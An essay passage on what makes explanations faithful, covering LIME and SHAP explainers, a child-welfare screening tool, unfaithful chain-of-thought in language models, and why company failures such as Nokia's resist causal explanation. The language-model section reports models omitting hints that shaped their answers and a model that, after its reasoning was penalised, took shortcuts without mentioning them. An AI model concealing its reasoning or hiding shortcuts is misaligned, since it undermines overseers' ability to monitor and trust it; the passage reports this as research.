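Critics say that surrogates produce rationalisations, like the respectable reasons people invent for choices they have already made. Boris Babic and colleagues called such explanations "fool's gold" in 2021, because they give people a false impression of understanding the program. A surrogate reaches its answers differently from the program, and sometimes gives different answers.

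The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that both things are also true of idealised scientific models, which people can learn from all the same. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules and gives slightly wrong answers. Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies help in the same ways as good idealisations:

- They make the explanation simple enough to follow.
- They mark unimportant factors by setting their influence to zero, as LIME does when it greys out parts of a photograph.
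- They direct attention to the patterns the audience needs. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model of an endless population that reproduces without sex, because this makes the long-term rewards of sharing easier to see. LIME similarly concentrates on small changes to a case, which are usually the ones a loan applicant can make.

This is a good answer to the claim that surrogates can never provide understanding, but it is harder to show that a particular surrogate does. Fleisher's comparison with the gas law works least well for the factors that a surrogate sets to zero. Physicists set the forces between molecules to zero because they know these make almost no difference in a thin gas, but LIME may set a factor to zero because the explanation has reached its maximum length. If the limit is ten factors, the eleventh is left out even if it matters almost as much as the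 tenth, and the reader cannot tell it apart from a factor the program ignores.

LIME picks its altered cases at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this makes its explanations uncertain in ways that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this problem, since the altered cases closest to the original count most. A user can test this by running LIME several times. If the list of important factors keeps changing, the errors in it are not idealisations, because nobody chose them to help the reader.

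People who use an idealisation also need to know where it stops working. Suppose a refused applicant has 58 penalty points and needs fewer than 50. A surrogate built from small changes to her debt shows that each $1,000 she repays removes two points, so she repays $5,000 and expects to have 48. But under the lender's formula, only the first $3,000 of repayment removes points. She still has 52, and the lender refuses her again. The surrogate was accurate for repayments up to $3,000, but it didn't include that limit.

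People can make a similar mistake by generalising from one text to others. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) studied a program that judges whether film reviews are positive. In one review, the word "memorable" contributed 0.48 to the result on a scale from −1 to 1. It would be wrong to conclude that words that are more positive, such as "flawless", always contribute at least that much. Zhou and colleagues found that they did so only 3.1% of the time. To make a rule that was right about 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which is too wide to be very informative.

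Fleisher accepts that current methods have problems, including that they often give conflicting results about which factors matter most. He thinks people should judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, by how well they predict and how much they explain, because scientists can usually understand complex things only through models. But someone with access to a program is in a better position than a biologist studying the evolution of bats. The lender could have entered the lower debt and seen the 52 points before the applicant paid anything. When checking is this easy, there is little excuse for relying on an unchecked surrogate.

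The audience determines how thorough the check must be. Subhash and colleagues point out that a loan applicant needs a list with no false entries, since she may act on any of them. A scientist looking for new ideas about how proteins interact may accept some false entries to avoid missing a real one, because she can rule out the false ones later. Fleisher also holds that a lender owes a refused applicant the true reason for its decision. If it blames her income, her income must have led to the refusal. The idealisation defence therefore allows a lender to simplify its reasons but not to replace them.

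### Readers who want facts about the case

An explanation of a program can be faithful and still not tell its audience what they want to know. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The screeners usually have five to ten minutes per case. A program gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years.

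The researchers built a tool with several kinds of explanation, and 13 screeners tried it on realistic cases. The screeners found a list of the factors that raised or lowered the child's score helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, but found a feature for testing changes to a factor helpful in only 16.4%. They never chose the overview of which factors mattered most to the program in general.

Zytek and colleagues conclude that the screeners mostly wanted accurate information about the case, not a description of the model. In earlier interviews, the screeners had said they wanted to know why the program made its predictions, and one team wished it knew how the program "got to the score". These wishes are compatible, because a screener who asks why a score is high may hope to learn something she has missed about the child.

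The difference matters when the program has learned something odd. One list showed that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk score. A screener objected that she couldn't imagine this protecting a child. The entry could still be faithful, because missing dates may have coincided with lower risk in the data. It is useless for judging the child's safety, but it gives her a reason to trust the score less. Screeners may therefore need faithful explanations even if they are not interested in the program.

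The researchers made some explanations easier to understand without making them less faithful. They changed the original tool's "child has siblings: false" to "child does not have siblings". The program also counted a child's age several times, once as a number and again in categories such as "less than 1 year old", so they added these contributions together and showed one entry for age.

The tool also called factors that raised the score "risk factors" and those that lowered it "protective factors", to match the screeners' vocabulary. This change carried more risk, because a screener might well take "protective" to mean that a factor protects the child, when it means only that the factor lowered the program's score. The study doesn't show how often this happened or whether it led to worse decisions, since the cases used artificial data and the screeners rated the explanations themselves.

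### Mistaking the model for the world

Researchers also mistake explanations of a program for findings about the world, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that explained programs with LIME or with SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for a prediction among the inputs. The mistake appeared in 42% of the papers, and another 15% were ambiguous.

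To test how wrong an explanation can be, Ragodos and colleagues invented a rule for approving loans and used it to decide 5,000 simulated applications. They trained a program on those decisions, and it predicted new ones with 86% accuracy. They then used SHAP to explain its prediction for an applicant called John. SHAP's explanation gave the most weight to missed payments and counted being married against him, whereas under the real rule credit score mattered most and being married helped slightly.

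The result for missed payments comes from the question SHAP answers. For a program that simply adds up its inputs, the credit for an input is

effect of the input × (John's value − the average value).

Suppose each missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 2 points and the average applicant has missed 12. John has missed none, so he gets −2 × (0 − 12) = 24 points for his payment record. That is a sensible measure of how his record compares with other people's, but a researcher who saw only the positive number might conclude that missed payments help people get loans.

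This formula would give John positive credit for being married, so the result for marriage has a different cause. The program itself had probably learned the wrong relationship. In the simulated data, married people were more likely to have someone to guarantee the loan, and a program can predict well without learning how much each of two related factors matters. When Ragodos and colleagues made the factors independent, the explanations improved overall.

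The problem also appeared when the researchers created 100 more sets of data under nearly ideal conditions, with independent factors and programs that were 82% to 99% accurate. With more than 20 factors, SHAP usually got the direction of a factor's effect right less than half the time, and LIME did little better than chance.

Ragodos and colleagues also proved that LIME can recover the true effects if it explains the real rule directly, the rule adds up independent factors, and LIME uses enough samples. Outside a simulation, researchers don't have the real rule, so they need the program to have learned the right relationships and the explanation to describe the program correctly. Even a highly accurate program doesn't guarantee either. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using these explanations to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

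### When the program writes its own explanation

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Although this reasoning looks like the trace of an old expert system, which recorded the rules the program had applied, it is text that the model generates, and it may omit factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers can test for this by planting an influence, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with word pairs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In such cases, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Anthropic's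 Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one film came out before another and whether it came out after. Some models tended to answer yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so the arguments could not have been the real reason for both answers. The rate of such pairs ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

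Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore looks very unfaithful in one study and almost perfectly faithful in the other. The hint study counted only cases in which a known influence had changed the answer. The study of opposite questions counted all the pairs, and could detect only influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself. Neither figure measures how often a model's reasoning is misleading in ordinary use. But the hint study does show that people should not assume a factor had no influence just because the reasoning leaves it out.

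Training can make a model's written reasoning less candid. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

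## Why the cause of a company's failure often cannot be known

The managers, creditors and rivals of a bankrupt company may all have sensible theories about why it failed, but they can't rerun its history without one suspected cause to see whether it survives. By contrast, someone who doubts a language model's explanation of its own answer can change the question and run the model again.

### One event with many causes

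People can sometimes find the cause of an event that happened only once. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, engineers could cool the kind of seal it used and watch it lose its springiness. Companies have fewer parts that anyone can test separately. For example, no one can test in a laboratory how a sales team would have behaved under a different boss.

Investigators can look at similar companies instead, but there are too few of them. Suppose ten yes-or-no factors affect whether a phone maker survives, such as whether it writes its own software. Those factors can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and there have never been that many large phone makers. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz wrote about how organisations try to learn from so few cases.

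The combinations matter because causes interact. Imagine a furniture company that borrows heavily, loses its largest customer and then faces a rise in interest rates. It could have survived any two of these but not all three. The company would have survived without the loan, but it would also have survived if it had kept the customer or if interest rates had not risen. *The curse of agility* (Lamberg, Lubinaitė et al., 2021), a history of the phone maker Nokia, says that most historians reason about causes this way. They look for a set of factors that together were enough to produce the event, although none was enough by itself and a different set might also have produced it.

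The psychologists Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein distinguish *determinate* from *indeterminate* causation. Causation is determinate if enough investigation would establish the cause, as when a mechanic works out why a car won't start. It is indeterminate if no amount of investigation would lead to a single right answer, as is often the case with wars, elections and business failures. *Naturalistic investigations and models of reasoning about complex indeterminate causation* (Hoffman, Klein and Miller, 2011) examines how people interpret newspaper explanations of such events. Klein later proposed a "causal landscape" for mapping the many causes of an event.

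An indeterminate event still has causes. In the furniture company's case, we know exactly how the three causes worked, and the only difficulty is that none of them deserves to be called *the* cause. When a real company fails, people usually don't even know whether it would have survived without the loan.

### What perfect statistics leave open

Even good statistics can't always show why a particular company failed. Suppose a researcher has data on thousands of companies that are identical in every way she can measure, and a coin toss decided which of them took out a loan to expand. Of those that borrowed, 60% failed, and of those that did not, 40% failed. Harbour Foods borrowed and failed. The researcher can't work out from these figures the exact chance that it would have survived without the loan.

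Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the *probability of necessity*. They show that it can't usually be worked out from failure rates alone. To see why, we can sort the companies by what would happen to them with and without a loan. Here are two possible worlds, with 100 companies in each:

| Type of company | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails with or without the loan | 40 | 0 |
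| Fails only with the loan | 20 | 60 |
| Fails only without the loan | 0 | 40 |
| Survives with or without the loan | 40 | 0 |

In both worlds, 60 companies would fail if every company borrowed and 40 if none did, so the researcher would see the same failure rates in either world. But only a third of the companies that fail with a loan (20 of 60) would have survived without it in World 1, while all 60 would have in World 2.

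No possible world gives an answer outside this range. Let *a* be the share of companies that fail either way and *b* the share that fail only with the loan. Then:

1. Since 60% of borrowers fail, a + b = 0.6.
2. The chance that a failed borrower would have survived without the loan is b/0.6.
3. Companies that fail either way are among the 40% that fail without a loan, so *a* is at most 0.4. That makes *b* at least 0.2, and the chance at least 0.2/0.6 = 1/3.
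4. *a* can't be less than 0, so *b* is at most 0.6 and the chance is at most 0.6/0.6 = 1.

Tian and Pearl's general formula, for a failure rate of p with the loan and q without it, is

max(0, p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p.

They also prove that these bounds cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. With data on a million more companies, the researcher would be surer of the 60% and the 40%, but she still would not know which world she lives in.

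The answer would be exactly one third if loans never saved a company that would otherwise have failed. Although a similar assumption is reasonable for many poisons, which rarely cure people, it is unreasonable for loans because some companies survive only by borrowing enough to replace an old factory or get through a bad winter.

The uncertainty could matter in court. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible for a harm if exposure to the danger more than doubled the risk. If nothing else explains the difference in risk, more than doubling it guarantees that the probability of necessity is above one half. The loan raised the risk from 0.4 to 0.6, a factor of only 1.5. If Harbour Foods' owners sued the bank, a judge could not tell from these figures whether the loan had more likely than not ruined the company.

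The judge could usually learn even less from real data, because companies choose whether to borrow. If struggling companies borrow more often, borrowers may fail more often for reasons unrelated to the loan. Tian and Pearl show that without experiments or added assumptions, records of which companies borrowed and which failed are consistent with any probability of necessity from 0 to 1.

More detailed data can help. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives narrower bounds by using other measured characteristics of the cases. Suppose the researcher discovers that half of the companies depend on a single customer. Of these, 90% fail with a loan and 30% without one. The figures for the other half are 30% and 50%, so the overall rates are still 60% and 40%. Applying the formula to each half separately gives these results:

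| Companies | Fail with loan | Fail without loan | Chance a failed borrower would have survived without the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on one customer | 90% | 30% | 67% to 78% |
| Have many customers | 30% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| All companies | 60% | 40% | 50% to 83% |

If Harbour Foods depended on one customer, the loan probably made the difference. If it had many customers, the researcher knows less than she seemed to before. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also narrow the bounds.

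Even an exact figure would describe a group of companies. If the chance were 70%, about seven in ten such failed borrowers would have survived without the loan, but Harbour Foods might be one of the other three.

### Accounts written after the result

Investigators can also ask the people who were there. Witnesses know things that tables of failure rates don't include, such as what the directors argued about. But they also know that the company failed, and hindsight bias can make the failure seem more predictable than it was.

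*The Nature of Explanation* (Tsang, 2022) illustrates this with Theranos, a start-up that promised to run dozens of blood tests from a single finger-prick. In 2013, when the company was valued at about $9 billion, a business professor might have said that Elizabeth Holmes founded it because she had discovered an opportunity to revolutionise blood testing. The technology did not work, and a jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, so there had been no such opportunity. Tsang thinks the best answer in 2013 was that Holmes seemed to *believe* there was one. This would have explained her decision well whether the company succeeded or failed.

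Some failures, like that of Theranos, are fairly easy to explain. A company whose only product can't work will probably fail under any management. It is harder to explain why a company failed when it had good products, capable staff and plenty of money.

Knowing the result can affect how people describe even what they saw themselves. In an experiment reported in Staw's *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (1975), small groups of students used a company's financial records to estimate its future sales and earnings. Staw then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of their actual results. The groups told they had done well rated themselves as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating than the groups told they had done badly.

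Staw saw this as a problem for much research on organisations. If successful teams report better communication in a survey, good communication may have made them successful, or their success may have led them to remember their communication as good. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart if they survey teams only after the results are known.

A 1979 replication with the same main title, *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, found almost exactly the same effect in newly formed groups. It also tested students who had worked together for 12 weeks. The researchers thought these students would rely more on their own experience of the group, but that experience mattered less than expected compared with the false feedback. Judging a group's cohesion is vaguer than remembering who said what at a meeting, so the experiments cast more doubt on general descriptions of a company's culture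 than on memories of particular events.

People may also have reasons to favour certain explanations. *Attributing the causes of group performance* cites research showing that people accept responsibility for their group's successes and play down their part in its failures. In 1983, James Bettman and Barton Weitz looked for the same pattern in the shareholder letters in 181 annual reports. The letters tended to attribute bad results, more than good ones, to causes outside the company and beyond its control.

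Managers who blame outside events for bad results are not necessarily being dishonest. They plan for success, so when results are bad they may notice an unexpected recession more than their own decisions. Bettman and Weitz could not clearly establish whether this pattern came from a wish to look good or from the information managers had.

In 1984, Gerald Salancik and James Meindl found a different pattern in 18 years of letters from 18 companies. Companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more often than stable companies did. Salancik and Meindl concluded that managers of the unstable companies wanted to seem in control. A manager who accepts blame may therefore be protecting his reputation too, so investigators can't assume that confessions are true and excuses are false.

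Another problem is that failed companies often disappear before anyone studies them. Jerker Denrell argued in 2003 that this makes risky practices look better than they are, because the companies they ruined are missing from the comparison. Suppose, in the borrowing example, that 100 companies borrow, 100 do not, and each starts with a value of $1 million. Surviving borrowers grow by 50%, other survivors grow by 10%, and failed companies end up worth nothing.

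| | Borrowed | Did not borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Survivors | 40 | 60 |
| Value of each survivor | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Total value of the group | $60 million | $66 million |

The companies that borrowed failed more often than those that did not, and were worth less in total. But among the survivors, the borrowers grew five times as fast as the rest. A researcher who sees only the survivors and then investigates a cautious company that failed may well conclude that it failed because it was afraid to borrow.

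### Two explanations of Nokia's decline

Nokia made 49% of the smartphones sold in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34%, while Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. In 2011 Nokia gave up on its own smartphone software and adopted Microsoft's, and in 2013 it agreed to sell Microsoft its phone business.

In *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, Vuori and Huy (2016) blame fear. They argue that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, so they demanded new phones quickly. Middle managers feared their bosses and rival units more, so they agreed to deadlines they thought impossible and hid delays. One said his supervisor had told him to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. Another stayed silent about an unrealistic deadline because the thought of objecting made his heart race.

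As a result, top managers thought Nokia's software was in much better shape than it was. One recalled that products came out a year or two late, but people always said they were a month or two away. It never seemed worth starting an improvement that would take six months, so Nokia kept patching its old operating system, Symbian, to get the next phone out.

Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews between 2012 and 2014. To guard against hindsight bias, they asked people at different levels about the same events, pressed them for specific incidents and compared their answers with internal documents. These documents helped them rule out the theory that Nokia had not anticipated the iPhone. Its managers knew about the phone roughly a year in advance, and the chief executive had repeatedly asked for touch screens.

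They also asked former employees whether their explanation was right. Of the 23 people who heard it in person, 21 agreed. They sent a summary to 331 managers and received 37 replies, of which 34 confirmed the main findings. These checks make it likely that many people at Nokia were afraid and that bad news travelled slowly. They are weaker evidence that fear caused Nokia to lose the market, because the managers could not observe what would have happened without the fear, and nearly 90% of those who received the summary did not reply.

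Lamberg and colleagues instead blame Nokia's choices about technology and organisation. They describe Nokia as "making one decision slowly and others too fast". It kept Symbian for too long, although the system's many versions were not fully compatible, so an app written for one phone might not work on another. It also moved too quickly between possible replacements. It had already sold phones that ran on a system called Maemo when it abandoned that system to develop another, MeeGo, with Intel. Lamberg and colleagues list seven operating systems that Nokia worked on after the iPhone's launch.

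They trace these choices partly to Nokia's belief in "strategic agility", the ability to change direction quickly. Nokia constantly reorganised and encouraged its units to compete. The units then fought over resources, and small decisions took many meetings. Their evidence comes from 28 interviews with former executives and industry experts, and from annual reports, press coverage and other public records.

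Lamberg and colleagues reject fear as the reason Nokia lost its lead. They point out that Huy had studied fear in organisations long before he studied Nokia, so "the hammer existed before the nail". Vuori and Huy later also explained Nokia's recovery through managers' emotions, according to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*. This focus on emotions is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but specialists in fear may also be good at finding it where it exists.

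The two explanations are mostly compatible. Lamberg and colleagues say they can't explain why Nokia's managers believed in Symbian for so long. Vuori and Huy's explanation is that frightened employees kept telling the managers it was nearly fixed. Both studies also report that top managers did not know enough about software. Vuori and Huy compare these managers with Apple's Steve Jobs, who also frightened his staff but knew the technology too well for them to mislead him. If that is right, fear harmed Nokia only because its top managers also knew too little about software, much as the furniture company's loan was harmful only in combination with other troubles.

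The two explanations make different predictions about what would have saved Nokia, and nobody can test either one. If fear was the main problem, honest reports might have led the company to replace Symbian in time. If the main problem was competition between units, Nokia could have had honest reports and still divided its effort among too many systems.

Vuori and Huy accept that fear was not the only cause and expect other researchers to add to their account. Lamberg and colleagues make the stronger claim that Nokia's choices were together *sufficient* for its failure to produce a competitive smartphone. To know that, they would need to know that no company making those choices could have succeeded. They also say that all research on Nokia is tentative until its archives are open, which makes their firm rejection of fear as an explanation hard to justify.

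Lamberg and colleagues' account of Nokia's agility also shows how judgements can change with results. When Nokia lost market share to cheaper and slimmer phones in 2003 and 2004, it reorganised, and its sales recovered. Business writers then praised its agility. After 2007 Nokia kept reorganising but its sales fell, and Lamberg and colleagues call its agility a curse. They could be right that the same habit helped at first and did harm later. But people who judged the habit only by Nokia's sales would have changed their minds in the same way even if reorganising had made no difference.

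Other phone makers also lost share of the whole phone market between 2007 and 2010. Motorola fell from 14% to 2% and Sony Ericsson from 9% to 3%. Perhaps the shift from hardware to software would have hurt Nokia under almost any management. But Samsung adopted Google's Android system and increased its share from 13% to 18%. This suggests an established phone maker could succeed, but one example can't show that Nokia would have done the same with Android.

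### Why colleagues name different causes

Nokia's former employees might disagree about why it declined even if they were all honest and had perfect memories. Singell argues in *A Theory of Causal Explanations in Organizations* that people in different jobs see different parts of the same chain of causes.

Singell's example is a computer maker with poor sales. The company chose a large screen, which limited the battery and processor it could use, and these limits led to the poor sales. The product manager saw the choice of screen affect everything else, so she blames the screen. The sales manager deals with the finished computer and mostly sees that it is slow, so she blames the processor. She may tell the product team to "just" build a faster computer, which they can't easily do while keeping the large screen.

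According to Singell, this kind of disagreement depends on two conditions:

- The factors must be strongly connected. If the choice of screen had no effect on the processor, and the slow processor alone had hurt sales, both managers would probably have seen that.
- The original cause must be several steps away from the result. If the company had started by choosing a slow processor, and this had both hurt sales and forced the other choices, both managers would blame the processor.

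Singell supports this with a logical argument and a mathematical model, not data from real companies. But the argument fits Nokia quite well. Vuori and Huy say top managers paid attention mostly to customers and competitors, while middle managers paid attention mostly to their superiors and their immediate work. Nokia's software was tightly connected to its phones, and some decisions that shaped Symbian came years before the poor sales.

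The theory may also help explain why the researchers disagree. Vuori and Huy asked top and middle managers how they had dealt with each other, and the managers talked a lot about fear. Lamberg and colleagues looked for people with a strong technical background, who talked a lot about operating systems. Each group of researchers could have described its own part of the causal chain accurately.

Interviewing more people won't necessarily solve this problem. If the computer maker has fifty salespeople and five product designers, most of the staff will probably blame the processor. We know this is wrong because Singell's example gives the true chain of causes. An investigator at a real company would have only the employees' accounts and whatever records the company had kept.

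## What makes an explanation good when the cause is unknown

An investigator who can't establish the cause of a failure may still have to explain it. Suppose a bottle maker called Calder Glass borrowed heavily for a new furnace, lost the brewery that bought most of its bottles, and closed. Either the debt or the loss of the brewery might have been enough to close it, or it might have taken both. The bank, the staff and the shareholders all want to know why it failed.

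When the cause is unknown, people who ask only that an explanation fit the event and make sense to its audience can reject few explanations. "Too much debt", "the brewery left" and "the managers were complacent" all fit a single failure and are easy to follow. People who put faithfulness first can still demand that nobody claim more than the evidence supports, even though they can't demand proof. Helpful falsehoods are harder to defend, because Calder's investigators, unlike physicists studying gases, have no more accurate account to check a simplified one against.

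### Accounts that are good enough to act on

Weick thought people making sense of events mainly need an account good enough to act on, and that accuracy is secondary. *Plausibility over Accuracy* (2013), a set of notes on his book, quotes his remark that "Even if accuracy were important, executives seldom produce it." The notes give his reasons. People filter and distort information differently, so two managers can leave the same meeting with different facts. One clue can have several meanings. If the brewery cut its order in March, it might have disliked the bottles, sold less beer or had too many bottles in stock. Managers also have to trade accuracy for speed. If Calder had six weeks of cash left, a correct diagnosis after three months would have come too late.

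Acting on a rough account can also produce better evidence. In *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, Sally Maitlis, who studies organisations at Oxford, says that leaders often cannot get clarity by thinking before they act, so they need small experiments and quick feedback. Calder could have offered the brewery a lower price for a month. If orders had stayed low, that would have suggested price was not the problem.

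Accounts can even change the events they describe, which makes it harder to say what an accurate account would have been. *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) discusses doctors who expect an extremely premature baby to die and therefore withdraw life support. The death then seems to confirm the prediction, although nobody knows whether treatment would have saved the baby. Similarly, if Calder's suppliers had decided that it would fail and demanded cash in advance, they might have caused the failure.

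Weick liked to tell a story, from a poem by Miroslav Holub, about soldiers lost in a snowstorm in the Alps. One of them found a map in his pocket. It calmed them, so they camped until the storm passed and then used the map to find their way back. Their lieutenant later noticed that it was a map of the Pyrenees. The story illustrates how a wrong explanation can stop people from panicking and get them moving. But it is weak evidence that any map will do, because soldiers who died following a wrong map could not have told their story.

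### Whose account seems plausible

Schildt, Mantere and Cornelissen (2020), in *Power in Sensemaking Processes*, object that researchers have treated plausibility as if it had nothing to do with power. They define an account as plausible if people think it explains what they know about a situation and don't expect later observations to contradict it. People can nearly always find a contradiction if they look hard enough, or get rid of one by concentrating on something else. What they find plausible therefore depends on what they attend to, which powerful people can influence.

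Sometimes they do so deliberately, which Schildt and colleagues call *episodic* power. For example, Calder's chairman might have kept the loan off the agenda of the meeting about the company's troubles. *Systemic* power works through beliefs that people take for granted, and nobody has to intend it. If everyone at Calder believed that good managers invest in growth, the loan would not have looked like a mistake, and they would have been quicker to blame the brewery.

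Schildt and colleagues cite research on public inquiries, whose reports can turn a disturbing event into a coherent story that discourages further doubt and protects the institutions involved. They also describe a university merger whose leaders made it seem urgent and inevitable. Less powerful staff then focused on how to merge rather than whether to.

Company leaders and their critics can also find opposite accounts plausible. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reports that leaders tend to blame failures on outside events, while their opponents tend to blame the leaders. If plausibility is the only standard, neither side can show that the other is wrong, and the side with more authority will probably prevail.

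Schildt and colleagues' article builds its theory from other people's case studies, so it shows how power can shape an account but not how often this happens. They also point out that power can encourage doubt, as when a manager asks her staff for competing ideas. And powerful people can distort accurate accounts, for example by deciding who sees the company's records. But a standard of accuracy at least gives a junior accountant grounds to challenge the chairman. If she can show that Calder was missing loan payments before the brewery left, he has to answer her even if his own story is more appealing.

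### When people act on a wrong account

Weick's own studies of accidents are among the best evidence that plausibility is not enough. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. One captain had started his take-off without clearance, apparently believing the runway was free. His co-pilot had doubts but suppressed them. The co-pilot was his subordinate, and the captain had given him a qualification check two months earlier, as Schildt and colleagues recount from Weick's study.

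Another of Weick's studies concerns a forest fire in Mann Gulch, Montana, in 1949. The 16 firefighters expected to have it under control by ten the next morning, which was reasonable given what they had seen. Then the fire crossed the gulch and raced uphill towards them. Their foreman set fire to the grass in front of him, so that the main fire would have nothing to burn there, and told the others to join him. This made no sense to them and they ran. The foreman lay down in the ashes and survived, but 13 of the others died.

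The Mann Gulch fire is evidence that accuracy and understandability both matter. The belief that the fire was easy to control was plausible but wrong, and it put the men in danger. The foreman was right that burnt grass would be safe, but this didn't save anyone else because he had no time to make them understand it. Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book about the fire, written decades later, so his study is also a reconstruction of an event that nobody can repeat.

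Weick himself observed that people often don't correct a plausible account when it goes wrong. Once they have an explanation, they tend to interpret contrary information as confirming it. In 2005, London police shot an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Schildt and colleagues note that the man had stopped to pick up a newspaper, which should have made the officers question whether he was a bomber, but they ignored it.

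Weick's solution was to believe an account and doubt it at the same time. His example is a safety rule that requires firefighters to have lookouts, communication, at least two escape routes, and safety zones. The lookouts and communication help them fight the fire they think they are facing, while the escape routes and safety zones protect them if they are wrong about it. A company can similarly act on its best guess about why sales are falling while keeping enough cash to survive if the guess is wrong.

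This makes Weick's position more reasonable than the phrase "plausibility rather than accuracy" suggests, but it also limits where the position applies. A wrong belief about a fire tends to become obvious quickly, while a wrong explanation of why Calder closed may never be discovered, because Calder won't make any more decisions. People who explain past failures therefore have more reason to worry about accuracy than people who must act at once and will soon see the results.

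### Learning that is shared and learning that is valid

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) separates two standards for what organisations learn from rare events. Learning is *reliable* if it gives members a common, stable interpretation of what happened, and *valid* if it helps them understand, predict and control their environment. A company's members can agree completely about its past and still be wrong, so "shared" is a clearer word than "reliable", which usually suggests that something is right.

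Levitt and March describe how learning can be shared without being valid. In what they call *superstitious learning*, people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about what caused the results. When times are very good, only exceptionally bad methods fail, so a company credits whatever it happens to be doing. Suppose a bottle maker starts holding sales meetings every Monday, and a hot summer then raises sales of bottled drinks across the country. Its managers may all conclude that the meetings work. In a bad enough slump, every method fails, so they may drop a good one.

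A company's targets can have the same effect. If managers reset a sales target every month to roughly match current sales, whether they beat it the next month is close to random, but they will still look for reasons when they do.

Shared beliefs can also survive failure. Levitt and March report that when a policy fails, its supporters tend to conclude that the company didn't pursue it vigorously enough. For example, if the meetings stop working, their supporters may propose holding them twice a week.

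Agreement can even make it harder to learn the truth. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes a computer model in which employees gradually adopt their company's beliefs, and the company changes its own beliefs according to how far the employees agree. The simulated companies did better when employees were slower to adopt the company's beliefs. A company can't learn from a new employee's suspicion that the brewery is unreliable if she drops the idea in her first week. The model shows that agreeing too soon can hurt a company, but not how often real companies do it.

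March and colleagues suggest that organisations can learn more from a few events by examining each in more detail, interpreting it in several ways, and considering events that nearly happened. Airlines, for example, can study near-collisions as well as collisions. But even near misses need interpretation. If a pilot narrowly avoids another plane, the airline could conclude either that its flights are dangerous or that its pilots are good at avoiding accidents.

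Shared learning still has its own value. If Calder's former managers start a new company together, they may do better with one rough account of the failure than with five carefully argued ones that lead each of them to do something different. But they may mistake their agreement for evidence that the account is right.

### What accuracy can still require

Although nobody knows why Calder failed, people can still judge an explanation by several standards of accuracy. It should at least be consistent with all the evidence. If bank records show that Calder had repaid the loan a year before closing, loan payments can't have drained its cash in its final months. This requirement is useful but weak, because several conflicting explanations may fit all the evidence.

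An investigator should therefore ask how well the evidence fits each rival account, not just her favourite. Suppose Calder's liquidator, who sells the company's assets and reports on its failure, considers two accounts:

- The debt alone was enough to close Calder.
- Calder could afford the debt, and losing the brewery closed it.

For simplicity, she ignores the possibility that it took both, and starts by thinking the two accounts equally likely. She then discovers that Calder missed two loan payments *before* the brewery left. She estimates that this had an 80% chance of happening if the debt was enough to close the company, and a 20% chance if Calder could afford it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the debt was enough is now

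(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

Now suppose that she had discovered instead that managers were anxious in the last few months, and that this had a 90% chance of happening on either account. The probability would still be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%.

Vivid stories about anxious meetings might make the first account more convincing, but they would not make it more likely. This is one reason to be cautious about explaining Nokia's decline by fear, since people at a failing company may well be afraid no matter why it is failing.

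She should also state how uncertain she is. "The debt was probably enough to close Calder, but there is about a one in five chance that it was not" is only slightly harder to understand than "debt closed Calder", and much more accurate. But the 80% depends on her estimates, and another investigator might choose different ones. If she thought that companies that can afford their debts miss payments 40% of the time, that probability would fall to 67%. A range of reasonable answers would be more honest than a single figure.

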